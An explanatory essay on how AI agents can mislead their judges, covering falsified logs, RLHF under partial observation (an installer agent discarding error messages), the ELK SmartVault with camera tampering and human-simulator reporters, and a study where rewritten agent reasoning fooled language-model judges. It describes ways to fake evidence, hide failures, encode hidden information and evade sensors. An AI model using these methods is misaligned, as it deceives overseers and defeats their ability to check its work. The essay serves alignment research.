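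When 95% of failures produce a "pass" log, the same rate as successes, the log carries no information about whether a run succeeded. A judge who still trusts the logs is 95.7% confident that each of the 950 runs with a "pass" log succeeded, but 285 of them failed. She is right about 680 of the 1,000 runs, slightly fewer than the 700 she would get right by passing every run without reading the logs.

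A judge who knows about the falsification puts the chance of success at 70% for every run. She is no longer overconfident, but she can't tell which 300 runs failed. Her knowledge helps with decisions about the agent as a whole, such as whether to release it, but not with deciding which repairs to send back for more work.

The last row shows that an agent can falsify too much. If every failed run shows "pass", the 35 runs that don't show "pass" must all be successes, and a judge who knows this can do slightly better than chance.

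### A rational judge who knows how the evidence was chosen

Economists have studied how far someone can sway a fully rational judge by choosing what evidence to produce. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. The judge wants only to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses the investigation, including whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, and the law requires him to report the full result.

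With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is probably innocent. If an investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 1,000 defendants, it points to guilt for 300 who are guilty and 300 who are innocent. The judge knows how it works, so she puts the chance of guilt at 50% for each of these 600. The model assumes that she settles ties in the prosecutor's favour, so she convicts all 600, or 60% of defendants, even though she knows that only 30% are guilty. If the investigation pointed to guilt for one more innocent person, the chance would fall below 50% and she would convict nobody.

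The judge reaches the correct verdict for 700 of the 1,000 defendants, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without an investigation. The prosecutor wins twice as many convictions as he would under full disclosure. Kamenica and Gentzkow rule out any influence on the judge's preferences, and she makes no mistakes in reasoning, so the whole effect comes from how the evidence relates to the facts.

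Their model assumes that the prosecutor cannot distort or hide a result once he knows it. According to *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024), if he can say whatever he likes, a rational judge ignores him and always acquits. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a sender never gains more in other communication games than in theirs, so this prosecutor can get at most a 60% conviction rate from a judge who understands his incentives. That limit does not apply if the judge misunderstands the investigation. If it pointed to guilt for everyone and she still believed that it did so for only 3/7 of the innocent, she would convict all 1,000.

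The same effect applies to the software judge if she uses her beliefs to pass or fail each run. Suppose she passes any run that more likely succeeded than not. With honest logs, she passes 695 runs. If the agent falsifies its logs until they carry no information, and she knows it, each run still has a 70% chance of being a success. She therefore passes all 1,000 runs, 305 more than with honest logs, even though the agent never deceived her.

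She could require 90% confidence instead. If the logs were uninformative, she would then reject every repair, including 700 good ones. But an agent that could commit to a known rate of falsification could still exploit the rule by showing "pass" for every success and for 77 failures. All 777 would pass, because 700 out of 777 is just over 90%.

### Feedback from people who see only part of the work

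Developers often train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of results, as in OpenAI's backflip experiment. Earlier mathematical analyses assumed that these people saw everything the agent did. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out what happens when the people comparing results see only part of it.

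In their model, a run is a sequence of states $\vec s$, and its true value to the human is the return $G(\vec s)$, the sum of the rewards for the states in it. The human sees only the observations $\vec O(\vec s)$. From these they form a belief $B$, which assigns probabilities to the runs that might have taken place. They then value the run at its expected return under that belief:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s) = \mathbb{E}_{\vec s\,' \sim B(\cdot \mid \vec O(\vec s))}\big[G(\vec s\,')\big]$$

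When the human compares two runs, they are more likely to choose one the more its $G_{\text{obs}}$ exceeds the other's. The training program, however, treats the choices as if the human had seen the states. Lang and colleagues show that if each state always produces the same observation, the program learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of $G$, apart from a constant, when given unlimited comparisons. Training then favours the policy with the highest $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$, the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$ over the policy's runs, although the human would have wanted the policy with the highest $J(\pi)$, the average of $G$.

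The human can overestimate a run or underestimate it. Lang and colleagues define the overestimation error as $E^+ = \max(0, G_{\text{obs}} - G)$ and the underestimation error as $E^- = \max(0, G - G_{\text{obs}})$. Their averages over a policy's runs are $\bar E^+$ and $\bar E^-$. The paper uses these averages to define two ways in which a policy can go wrong, compared with a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

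- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy raises the human's overestimation error, $\bar E^+(\pi) > \bar E^+(\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and looks better, $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) > J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})$.
- **Overjustification:** the policy lowers the human's underestimation error, $\bar E^-(\pi) < \bar E^-(\pi_{\text{ref}})$, but does worse work, $J(\pi) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}})$.

Scott Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, illustrated both with housework in a conversation with Filan, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. A child who sweeps dirt under the couch makes the house look cleaner than it is, which is deceptive inflation. A child who carries the broom through the living room so the parents will notice is overjustifying. The parents now know the child is cleaning, but the detour takes longer and disturbs their TV watching.

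Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything or to model the human. Emmons explained that the definitions are meant to cover behaviour an agent finds by trial and error. The choice of reference policy matters more. If the reference were a policy that teaches the human as much as possible, an agent could count as deceptive for failing to read out the phone book. Lang and colleagues instead use the policy that is best by the human's true preferences as the reference.

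Their main theorem also assumes that each state always produces the same observation. Suppose training selects a policy $\pi$ that is not truly optimal, and a truly optimal policy $\pi^*$ does not maximise $J_{\text{obs}}$. Then $\pi$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to $\pi^*$. The proof starts from the fact that $E^+ - E^- = G_{\text{obs}} - G$ for every run. Averaging over a policy's runs gives

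$$\bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi).$$

The selected policy looks better than $\pi^*$ and is really worse, so the right-hand side is larger for $\pi$ than for $\pi^*$. The left-hand side must be larger too, which gives

$$\big[\bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^+(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\bar E^-(\pi^*) - \bar E^-(\pi)\big] > 0.$$

At least one of the brackets must be positive. If the first is positive, the policy shows deceptive inflation, and if the second is, it shows overjustification.

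The theorem covers faults in the judge as well as in the evidence, because $B$ can be any belief, however foolish. In the conversation with Filan, Emmons imagined a person who sees a robot open the refrigerator and concludes that it has cleaned the whole house. A more sensible judge would fix that error. The paper's main example is harder to fix, because two very different runs leave the same log.

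### An installer that hides its errors

In this example, an agent sets up a computer for graphics-card computing. It installs the drivers, which always works if it does this first, and can then try to install a package called CUDA, which works with probability $p$. The human sees only a log file. The agent can attempt CUDA with normal logging, attempt it with a command that discards error messages, or stop after the drivers. The possible runs have these returns:

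| What happened after the drivers | What the log shows | True return |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed, with or without the discarding command | Drivers and CUDA installed | 11 |
| CUDA failed with normal logging | Drivers installed, CUDA error | −4 |
| CUDA failed and the agent discarded the error | Drivers installed | $-4-r$ |
| The agent stopped | Drivers installed | 1 |

The number $r \ge 0$ is how much the human minds a hidden failure over and above the failure itself. A hidden failure and an early stop leave the same log. Let $p_H$ be the probability that a human who sees this log assigns to a hidden failure. They value the log at $1 - p_H(5+r)$, while a visible failure is worth −4. Hiding the error therefore looks better than showing it whenever

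$$1 - p_H(5+r) > -4, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p_H < \frac{5}{5+r}.$$

With $r = 1$, training will favour hiding unless the human is more than about 83% sure that a log with no mention of CUDA hides a failure. With $r = 20$, the human only needs to be more than 20% sure. When Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents with different values of $r$ and $p_H$, the agents switched from hiding errors to showing them at exactly the values the formula predicts.

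Making the human more suspicious does not always solve the problem. If $p$ is below one third, attempting CUDA is not worth the risk and the agent should stop after installing the drivers. Suppose $p$ is 0.1, $r$ is 1 and the human is 90% sure that the short log hides a failure. Stopping has a true return of 1, but the human values it at −4.4. Attempting CUDA with normal logging has an average return of −2.5, which the human estimates correctly. Training then produces overjustification, where the agent makes an attempt that will probably fail because normal logging shows that it hid nothing.

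No level of suspicion lets the human value both runs correctly. They overestimate the return of a hidden failure by $(1-p_H)(5+r)$ and underestimate that of an honest stop by $p_H(5+r)$. These errors always add up to $5+r$, the difference between the two true returns, so changing $p_H$ only shifts error from one run to the other. To get both right, the human needs a different log for each run.

In a second example, the agent installs Python and can then install a package called NumPy. Normal logging records only errors, so a successful NumPy installation leaves the same log as skipping it. The agent can choose detailed logging, which proves success but produces output that the human would rather not read. If the human readily assumes that NumPy is installed, training favours skipping the installation. If they doubt it, training favours installing it with detailed logging. Training doesn't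 favour the better policy, installing NumPy with normal logging, in either case.

These failures can occur however the model's human answers, as a small example from Lang and colleagues shows. An agent can aim for any of three outcomes, here called A, B and C, and the human most wants A. B is worse but looks identical to A, while C looks different. Attempts at A occasionally end in C, whereas attempts at B or C always succeed. Since A and B look the same, any reward function that the program learns from the comparisons gives them equal reward. If that reward is higher than C's, the agent aims for B, because aiming for A risks ending in C. If C's reward is higher, the agent aims for C.

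### What feedback leaves undetermined

Part of the trouble is that the training program is built on the false assumption that the human saw everything. Lang and colleagues therefore ask whether a program given the human's exact beliefs after each observation could infer the true return function $G$ from the human's choices.

It can do so only up to a certain *ambiguity*. Let $\mathbf{B}$ be the operation that turns a return function into the human's estimates, one for each possible set of observations. Let $\mathbf{\Gamma}$ be the operation that turns rewards for single states into returns for whole runs. A return function $\tilde G$ fits all the human's choices exactly when

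$$\tilde G = G + G' + c, \qquad G' \in \ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \mathbf{\Gamma},$$

where $c$ is a constant. The condition on $G'$ has two parts. It must average to zero under the human's beliefs for every observation, so that adding it changes none of their estimates. It must also be a return function that some set of state rewards could produce. If only $G' = 0$ meets both conditions, the choices determine $G$ apart from the constant.

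In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent discarded error messages, because there were no errors to discard. If the human considers the two cases equally likely, their feedback reveals only the average of the two returns, which is 11. A return function that assigns 111 to success with the discarding command and −89 to success without it has the same average, so it fits the feedback equally well. An agent trained on that function would learn to discard errors. The NumPy example has no such ambiguity, so a program given the human's beliefs can recover the true returns.

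Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated human in four cases, all with $r = 1$:

| Case | What the human believes after the short log | Standard RLHF selects | RLHF that models the belief selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, $p = 0.5$ | 50% chance of a hidden failure | Hiding errors | Hiding errors |
| CUDA, $p = 0.1$ | 90% chance of a hidden failure | A visible attempt | Stopping (best) |
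| NumPy, $p = 0.5$ | 90% chance that NumPy is installed | Skipping NumPy | Normal logging (best) |
| NumPy, $p = 0.5$ | 10% chance that NumPy is installed | Detailed logging | Normal logging (best) |

Standard RLHF failed in all four cases, and modelling the belief led to the best policy in three of them. The ambiguity in the CUDA example caused the remaining failure. It is also present in the second row, where the paper attributes the good result to luck.

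These are toy problems, and the program had the human's exact beliefs. When there is no ambiguity, the paper proves that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. In one of the paper's examples with ambiguity, some return functions that fit the feedback lead to policies even worse than the ones standard RLHF selects.

### A judge who already knows the agent's policy

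The paper includes one exception in which partial evidence does not harm training. If the human knows the agent's exact policy and how its environment works, and updates their beliefs perfectly, then $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi)$ for every policy, so training favours the policy that is really best.

This is compatible with the proof that no judge can tell apart runs with identical evidence. In the software example, a judge who knows how the agent falsifies its logs gives every run a 70% chance of success, which is correct on average. With honest logs, she would give 95.7% to 695 runs and 11.5% to the other 305, which also averages 70%. Falsifying the logs therefore gains the agent nothing on average, even though the judge can no longer pick out the failures.

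The exception holds only if the judge reports an expected value instead of a verdict. A rational judge's beliefs average out to the truth whatever the investigation, so a score proportional to those beliefs does too. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that a prosecutor can benefit when the judge's action is not linear in her beliefs, as with a pass mark. This is why the same knowledgeable judge could give the agent 305 extra passes when she had to choose between pass and fail.

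The exception also requires knowledge that makes the evidence unnecessary. A developer who already knew how often the agent succeeds, for example, would not need to test it. Lang and colleagues note that the human in this case could give correct feedback without observing anything, by working out the policy's expected return directly, and they call the case unrealistic.

Lang and colleagues also assume that observations depend only on the state of the environment and not directly on the agent's actions. In the CUDA example, the agent affects the log indirectly, by bringing about a state that produces a misleading log. The assumption excludes an agent that tells the human what happened, such as one that manages someone's savings and reports growth when there is none. The paper leaves this case aside, but one could extend the model to cover it by counting the agent's messages as part of the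 state, since a false line in a file is also part of the computer's state.

### Crediting feedback to what the human believed

Lang and Forré (2025) develop the idea of modelling the human's beliefs in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, returning to the robot hand that seemed to grasp a ball while hovering in front of it. If the developers know that the human believed the hand was holding the ball, they can treat the approval as approval of grasping, then reward real grasps and stop rewarding the illusion.

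In the earlier paper, the human assigned probabilities to entire sequences of states, which Lang and Forré consider unrealistic. In their model, the human thinks in *features*, higher-level properties of a run such as whether the hand grasped the ball. Each run has a true strength for each feature, and the human has a believed strength after seeing the observations. The human values the run by adding up the believed strengths, each weighted by how much they like the feature. If the developers know the believed strengths, they can work out the weights from the human's ratings and apply them to the true strengths.

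This works only if the beliefs vary enough. Suppose the features are "the hand is near the ball" and "the hand grasps the ball", and in every clip the human believes either both or neither. The ratings then reveal only the combined weight of the two features. A clip in which the human believes the hand is near the ball but not grasping it would separate the two weights. Lang and Forré call a model *complete* when no such ambiguity remains.

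Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody can write down a person's beliefs exactly, or even list the features a person uses. They therefore require only a model that *covers* the true one, meaning it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows. If a covering model is also complete, developers can use it in place of the true one. Lang and Forré propose building such models from large general-purpose AI models, whose internal representations may contain the features people use, but leave testing this to future work.

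The method corrects what the developers learn about the human's values. To use those values, they still need the true features of each run, which requires a better record of what happened than the human's. In a simulation they have one, because the program stores the positions of the hand and the ball. For the kitchen floor, the photographs may be the only record. The developers can know that the manager likes clean floors and believed tonight's floor was clean without knowing whether it was.

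### Could a cleverer judge notice?

Falsified evidence is rarely perfect, so a sharper judge might notice that the shadows in a photograph are wrong, or that a log shows a run finishing too quickly. The bound $(1+d)/2$ is the most that such a judge can achieve.

Suppose the software agent makes "pass" appear in 95% of its failures, but 40% of these falsified logs carry a date from before the run began, which genuine logs never do. A judge who reads only the word "pass" has a balanced accuracy of 0.5. A judge who also checks the dates finds one that is too early in 38% of all failures. The distance $d$ is now 0.38, so the best balanced accuracy is 0.69. Out of 300 failures, the second judge catches 114 that the first would have passed.

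Improving the judge further does not help, because another 171 failures have "pass" logs identical to those of successes. If she passes the runs whose logs show "pass" and a correct date, about 20% of the runs she passes are failures. Checking dates also helps only while the agent keeps making the mistake. Once it copies the date correctly, $d$ returns to 0 and the best balanced accuracy returns to 0.5.

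In practice, a judge may perform well below the bound, in which case a better judge would help. A low score on falsified evidence may be due to the evidence itself, or the judge may have overlooked a difference that was there. Calculating $d$ would distinguish these cases, but it requires knowing how often successes and failures produce each kind of evidence, including falsified evidence. Developers can measure these frequencies when they create the falsified cases themselves. When an agent falsifies evidence on its own, they first need another way to find out which runs failed.

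A clever judge might also ask for more evidence, as the office manager does when she walks down to the kitchen. This can work very well, and the proof allows for it because $e$ then includes both the photographs and what she saw on the floor. The two distributions are easier to tell apart, so $d$ and the bound both rise. How far they rise depends on whether the agent can falsify the new evidence too. If the manager installs a second camera and the robot can replace both sets of pictures with a matching pair from a clean night, $d$ is still 0.

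## A thought experiment about a vault, a camera and a simulated human

Even if an agent can falsify every sensor, its own model of the world may still provide evidence. The kitchen robot's internal calculations, for example, may keep track of dirt that its false pictures leave out. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how developers could train an AI to report such facts. They wrote for the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation, and explain the problem, ELK for short, with a story about a diamond.

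### Guarding a diamond by camera

The SmartVault is an imaginary building full of sensors and machinery that protect a diamond from thieves. Its owner can watch the diamond through a camera but cannot operate the machinery, so an AI does. The main part of the AI is the *predictor*. It takes the latest footage and a possible plan, which is a sequence of commands to the machinery, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries out the plan. People judge some of these predicted videos. Another model learns to predict their judgments, and the AI searches for plans whose videos people would approve.

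People can understand a plan that simply shuts a door, but many plans are far too complicated to follow. One of these might trap the thief. Another might let the thief put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and walk out with the real one, or leave a convincing fake in its place. In each case the predicted video shows a diamond on its pedestal, and people approve the plan.

This is input tampering without any manipulation of the judge. People judge each plan before the vault carries it out, so the plan cannot yet have changed what they want. Christiano and colleagues point out that the search works like a method Everitt and colleagues analysed, in which an agent judges its plans by its current reward function. A false picture still earns approval under that method. A new judge who saw the same video would make the same mistake, but either judge would avoid it if shown a video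 of the empty pedestal.

An appendix to the ELK report treats manipulation as a separate problem with its own remedy. An AI that is supposed to gain money and influence on people's behalf might find it easier to make them content with poor results. The appendix proposes having each possible future evaluated by a person who does not live in it, so that making the people in that future easy to please would not raise the score. But this evaluator still has to ask the AI what happens there, so the remedy depends on the AI answering honestly.

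Honest answers about the facts would not prevent manipulation either. The appendix imagines someone who watches a skillfully chosen ten-second advertisement and five years later decides to devote their life to making paperclips. Nothing in the years between looks wrong to them. A reporter that truthfully answered every question they knew how to ask might never mention the advertisement.

### Two reporters with the same training record

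The predictor has to account for whatever is producing the false image in order to predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond after a theft. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a *reporter*, a second model that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still in the room. A truthful reporter would give the judge new evidence. It could also provide a better record of events than the human's, which Lang and Forré's method lacked for the kitchen floor.

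The obvious way to train a reporter is on questions that people can answer with confidence. The developers let a weak AI run the vault, because people can easily follow its plans and see when it has tampered with the camera. People label what happened, and training adjusts the reporter until its answers match the labels. The developers hope the reporter will still answer truthfully when a stronger AI makes plans that nobody can follow.

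Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. The *direct translator* finds the part of the predictor's model that represents the diamond and puts it into human terms. For example, if the predictor stores what occupies each point in space, the translator finds the point with the diamond and checks whether it lies inside the vault. The *human simulator* works out what a person who saw the predicted video and the plan would believe.

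| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the thief | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| The thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| The thief takes it behind a crooked picture | An obvious fake | No | No |
| The thief takes it behind a perfect picture | The diamond | No | Yes |

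The training data contain cases like the first three, where the two reporters agree. They disagree only in the fourth, which people cannot label correctly. If some labels are wrong, the human simulator fits them better than the direct translator does, because it reproduces the mistakes. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this problem aside and assume perfect labels. Even then, neither reporter makes any errors in training, so the labels don't favor the truthful one.

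### Predicting a person exactly and predicting a wiser person

The human simulator imitates a human judge, so improving its predictions brings its answers closer to that judge's beliefs. If the judge is wrong about the diamond, the improved simulator will be wrong too.

Suppose the AI considers 1,000 plans. In 100 of them, the diamond is stolen while the camera convincingly shows it in place. A person would believe the diamond was safe in all 1,000. A crude simulator that mispredicts her at random 5% of the time will flag about five of the thefts by accident, while a perfect simulator will flag none.

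The proof about identical evidence does not strictly apply to predicting a wiser person. The judges receive the plan as well as the video, and a plan that ends in theft contains different commands from one that doesn't. Someone with unlimited understanding of the machinery might work out from the commands alone that the diamond is gone. Christiano and colleagues consider several ways of bringing the judge closer to that understanding.

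The first strategy is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and then label the result. Suppose a person could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. Because the operator writes the label, a reporter that simulates the observer now gets the case wrong. But a reporter that simulates an unusually thorough observer, who checks all 100, gets every such case right. It fails only when the AI exploits something no person knows, such as an obscure property of transistors that corrupts the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless.

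AI assistants could teach people about transistors, and the ELK report assumes for the sake of argument that they would be honest, but training them may cost too much. A model that predicts how proteins fold may be much cheaper to train than one that can also explain the folding to a biologist. Similarly, the predictor could learn facts about the vault faster than the assistants could explain them. Christiano and colleagues want a solution that costs only a little more than training the original AI, because developers might otherwise skip it. Within that budget, even the best-informed human judge may know less than the predictor.

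A related idea came out of a competition the Alignment Research Center held in early 2022. Developers could train the reporter on a series of increasingly careful judges, $H(1), H(2), \ldots, H(N)$, and hope that it extrapolates to the truth. According to the center's *ELK prize results*, the reporter might instead learn to imitate some $H(M)$ with $M$ greater than $N$. This judge would be better than any in the training data but could still miss some kinds of tampering.

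Fewer plans can fool a wiser judge, which is a real gain. But the AI searches for whatever the judge will approve, so the plans it finds may well be ones that still fool the judge.

### Sensors the AI does not expect

Developers could also install more cameras. Christiano and colleagues think this is worth doing but wouldn't rely on it. A sophisticated plan might defeat every camera at once, and they don't want to keep adding sensors indefinitely to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI. Sending in an inspector might also fail in the worst case, because the AI could incapacitate the inspector and write the report itself.

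A subtler proposal is to withhold some sensors from the predictor. For example, the developers could install a hidden microphone and never train the predictor to predict its readings, but play its recordings to the people who label the training data, who may then notice tampering that the camera missed. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes how this could fail. The reporter could learn to predict the readings of all the sensors, including the microphone, and then predict what a person would conclude from the full set. The AI would have to work out that the microphone exists, either by detecting it or by learning how the developers have behaved in the past. It would not need to be certain, since it could predict what a microphone would record and what a person would conclude from hearing it.

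One reply is that developers control the data the AI receives. If all of those data come from before the microphone was installed, and none describe the developers' habits, the AI seems unlikely to plan around it. Developers could also train the model that scores plans to rely on the microphone whenever it conflicts with the camera. When they use this model to choose plans, they always give it the same recording of an uneventful night. Fooling the real microphone then doesn't raise a plan's score, so the AI has no incentive to tamper with it, and the real recordings remain a useful check on whether the diamond is safe.

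However, an AI that knows a lot about people will know that they build microphones, and removing that knowledge could make it worse at its job. The developers can also spoil the secret themselves if they keep checking the hidden microphone and adjusting the AI until the recordings sound right, because this in effect trains the AI against the microphone.

The disagreement is therefore about how much an AI can infer from what its developers let it see. The hidden microphone may work well for a narrow system with carefully chosen data, but the counterexample is more worrying for a system that has read widely about human security practices.

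### Imaginary sensors and new experiments

Another proposal needs fewer physical sensors. The developers place sensors at random positions, record their readings, and train a model to predict the reading of any sensor from its description. People could then check the predicted readings of hundreds of imaginary sensors before deciding whether the diamond is safe.

The Alignment Research Center raises two objections to asking the AI what a nonexistent sensor would have shown. First, every sensor in the training data really existed, so the AI may treat the description of a sensor it knows is not there as a sign that something odd has happened to the data, and its prediction could be useless. Second, if the sensor had existed, the AI might have found it and tampered with it, and the correct prediction would then be the falsified reading.

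Developers could try to train the model to predict what tamper-proof sensors would record. They might record a microphone, let a robot arm damage it, swap in an identical new one, and splice the recordings together with a warning signal covering the damage. A model that predicts silence from damaged microphones would predict the edited recording badly, so training should favour one that predicts a working microphone throughout. But training could also produce a model that predicts how the developers edit recordings. Like the human simulator, that model would be little help in detecting tampering the developers had not thought of.

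People could also investigate after the vault has acted. A second AI might propose an experiment, such as building an X-ray machine to check whether the pedestal is empty. But the sensors that record the experiment may be unreliable by then. The second AI could also raise a false alarm by tampering with a sensor to make a safe room look suspicious.

A test that assumes exposing real tampering takes fewer steps than faking it could fail, as the Alignment Research Center shows. Suppose that tampering for $10N + 100$ steps produces a deception that takes $N$ steps to undo. A simple deception of 200 steps takes only 10 to undo, so the test would detect it. But if the AI spends 3,100 steps on tampering, undoing it takes 300, which is more than the 200 needed to create a simple deception from nothing. The test would then rate the heavily falsified room as safer than a room with no tampering.

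Hidden tampering may also resemble visible tampering. An AI that makes the camera show a diamond could probably have made it show an elephant with almost the same commands, and anyone would recognise the elephant as a fake. People could then reject plans that are only a few commands away from an obvious fake. This works unless small changes break the plan altogether. In an extreme counterexample, the AI begins by installing a device that cuts the AI's power if it departs from a fixed list of its next 50,000 actions. Changing one command then makes the vault stop working instead of making the camera show an elephant.

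### Looking for signs of a human simulator

The remaining proposals are attempts to tell the two reporters apart by how they work. Many came from the competition, which drew 197 entries. The Alignment Research Center awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000.

Some entrants proposed to reward reporters for being sensitive to what is really happening, by favouring those whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes. If two plans produce identical videos but only one ends in a theft, the human simulator gives the same answer for both and the direct translator gives different ones. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers. For each plan, it uses them to pick which situation to describe from those a person would consider consistent with the video, so its answers vary a great deal for reasons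 unrelated to the diamond.

Requiring the reporter's answers to be useful can rule out random answers. A second AI tries to infer the predictor's internal state from the answers, and the reporter gets a higher reward when the second AI does well. But the reporter can encode information in its choice of words without changing what the answers mean. Restricting it to short, mutually consistent answers makes this harder. It might still encode information in its answers to questions that the video doesn't settle, such as whether anyone has tampered with the camera.

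Another group of proposals penalises reporters that rely on the observations. The human simulator needs the predicted video, which the predictor works out last, while the direct translator needs only the earlier calculations about the diamond. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with a thief who puts a false screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond. Much later, the screen rips. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft, but the human simulator has to wait until the predictor has worked out whether anything will reveal it. Penalising the reporter for every calculation it has to wait for therefore seems to favour the direct translator.

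But the order can also be reversed. A careful thief might rig the camera first and steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the predictor has computed that the rigging will succeed, it can conclude that people will believe the diamond is safe, but it still has to compute whether the thief will steal it. A reporter that stops once it has determined what people will believe now finishes sooner than the direct translator, so the penalty favours the wrong reporter.

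A different test relies on gradual change. In one prize-winning entry, a thief repeatedly hides the diamond behind a screen, taking 1 second to put the screen up the first time and half as long on each later attempt. By the tenth attempt, the screen goes up in about two thousandths of a second, between two frames of video. The direct translator reports a theft every time. The human simulator reports the first nine thefts, then reports that the diamond is safe. Developers could penalise such jumps if the predictor represents similar situations in similar ways, but it may not. If it represents the world in sentences, for example, adding the word "not" changes the representation only slightly, even though the new sentence describes a very different situation.

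Perhaps the simplest idea is to prefer the simpler reporter, but this can favor the human simulator when the predictor's model is large. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the direct translator needs only something like a dictionary, but only the dictionary grows with the predictor's model. Christiano and colleagues give an example in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. Their predictor tracks every cell, while the people in this world see only rough totals and think in terms of moving objects. The direct translator must store the exact pattern of cells for each object, so it grows in proportion to the size of the objects. The human simulator grows more slowly, so it is the simpler of the two when the objects are large enough.

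### What the story assumes

The main assumption is that the AI knows the diamond is gone. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge and rely on clear cases, where something in the AI's calculations reliably tracks the diamond and helps the AI make better predictions. If a thief quickly swaps the diamond for a fake, there is a plain fact for the AI to know. But people may disagree about whether a theft has taken place if someone replaces the diamond's atoms one by one over many years, and the ELK report leaves such cases aside.

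The assumption that the predictor keeps track of the diamond can fail. Suppose the thief permanently fixes a picture over the lens. The predictor can then forecast the video perfectly without tracking the diamond. If nothing else requires it to do so, the direct translator will have no information about the diamond to translate. Belief-based rewards also depend on the predictor tracking the diamond.

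The thought experiment also focuses on the worst case. Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a game in which a builder proposes a way to train the reporter and a breaker looks for any coherent situation, however unlikely, in which it would fail. Many of the counterexamples assume that the predictor reasons with a Bayesian network, a set of variables linked by probabilities. Nobody expects a real AI to be that simple, but they reason that a method that works for complicated systems should also work for a simple one.

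Answers that match human labels perfectly do not establish that a reporter is truthful, because the human simulator matches them too. The counterexamples do not show how often training would produce a human simulator. The Alignment Research Center claims only that the failures it describes are possible, and accepts that the proposals may succeed in practice. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%. The ELK report also says that the simplest method, training on easy questions, might produce honest answers to hard ones. To find out, researchers need cases where they know what happened and the judge does not, and they have since built benchmarks for measurement tampering this way.

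## Experiments that vary the judge or what the judge is shown

Three 2026 studies of language-model judges varied either the judge or what the judge saw, using work whose true outcome the researchers already knew. One rewrote what agents said about their own work, another compared judges with simple statistical classifiers, and the third removed documents the judges needed. None gave a judge a falsified record of the outcome, so the studies are more directly relevant to evaluator manipulation than to input tampering.

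### Rewriting only the agent's reasoning

*Gaming the Judge* concerns agents that carry out tasks on websites, such as finding a product or booking a room. The record of each run contains a screenshot, the agent's stated reasoning and its action at every step. The researchers took 800 records from 659 tasks and had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite the reasoning, but left the actions and screenshots unchanged. Nine models that read text and images then judged the original and rewritten records.

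Some rewrites changed only the style, making the agent sound more confident or more careful. Others changed the content by inventing progress, blaming website faults that never occurred, or quietly redefining the task. In one run, the agent had to find a hot-spring package starting on March 30 but clicked March 31. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, correctly failed the run. When the rewritten reasoning claimed that the agent had selected March 30, the same judge passed it, although the click on March 31 was still in the record.

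A more confident style typically raised the false positive rate by 5 to 10 percentage points. Fabricated progress had the largest effect on average, but the effect varied greatly between judges. The researchers also tried a warning, which told the judge to rely on the actions and screenshots and not to trust the agent's reasoning blindly. These are the results for four of the nine judges:

| Judge | Failed runs it passed with the original reasoning | Rise after fabricated progress | Rise when the judge was warned |
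|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 6% | 7.5 points | 3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 7.5 points | 3 points |
| GPT-4o | 29% | 27 points | 18 points |
| Pixtral-12B | 42% | 36 points | 32 points |

The paper's headline figure, a rise of up to 90%, is relative. GPT-4o's false positive rate nearly doubled, from 29% to about 56%.

A judge's accuracy on the original records predicted its robustness poorly. GLM-4.1V and Claude Sonnet 4 had almost the same F1 score, which combines the share of a judge's passes that are correct with the share of real successes it passes. But fabricated progress raised GLM-4.1V's false positive rate by 20 to 30 points and Claude Sonnet 4's by 7.5 points.

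The researchers also tried having the judge first list the key points that a successful run had to meet. This rubric helped some judges, but less consistently than the warning did. Taking a majority vote over many verdicts also helped a little. With 32 verdicts instead of 4, GPT-4o's relative rise under fabricated progress fell from nearly 93% to about 84%.

Strong warnings and removing the agent's reasoning altogether both made judges harder to fool, but they also lowered the judges' pass rate on real successes by 10 to 20 percentage points. *Gaming the Judge* concludes that these changes mostly made the judges stricter, without making them much better at telling real progress from invented progress. When the agent's reasoning is honest, it helps the judge understand what each click was for.

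The judges could have caught the false claims by comparing each one with the screenshots and actions, which were genuine, and o4-mini came much closer to doing so than Pixtral-12B. Difficulty in reading images explains at most part of the failure, because fabricated progress still raised GPT-4o's false positive rate by 17.5 points when the researchers replaced the screenshots with written captions.

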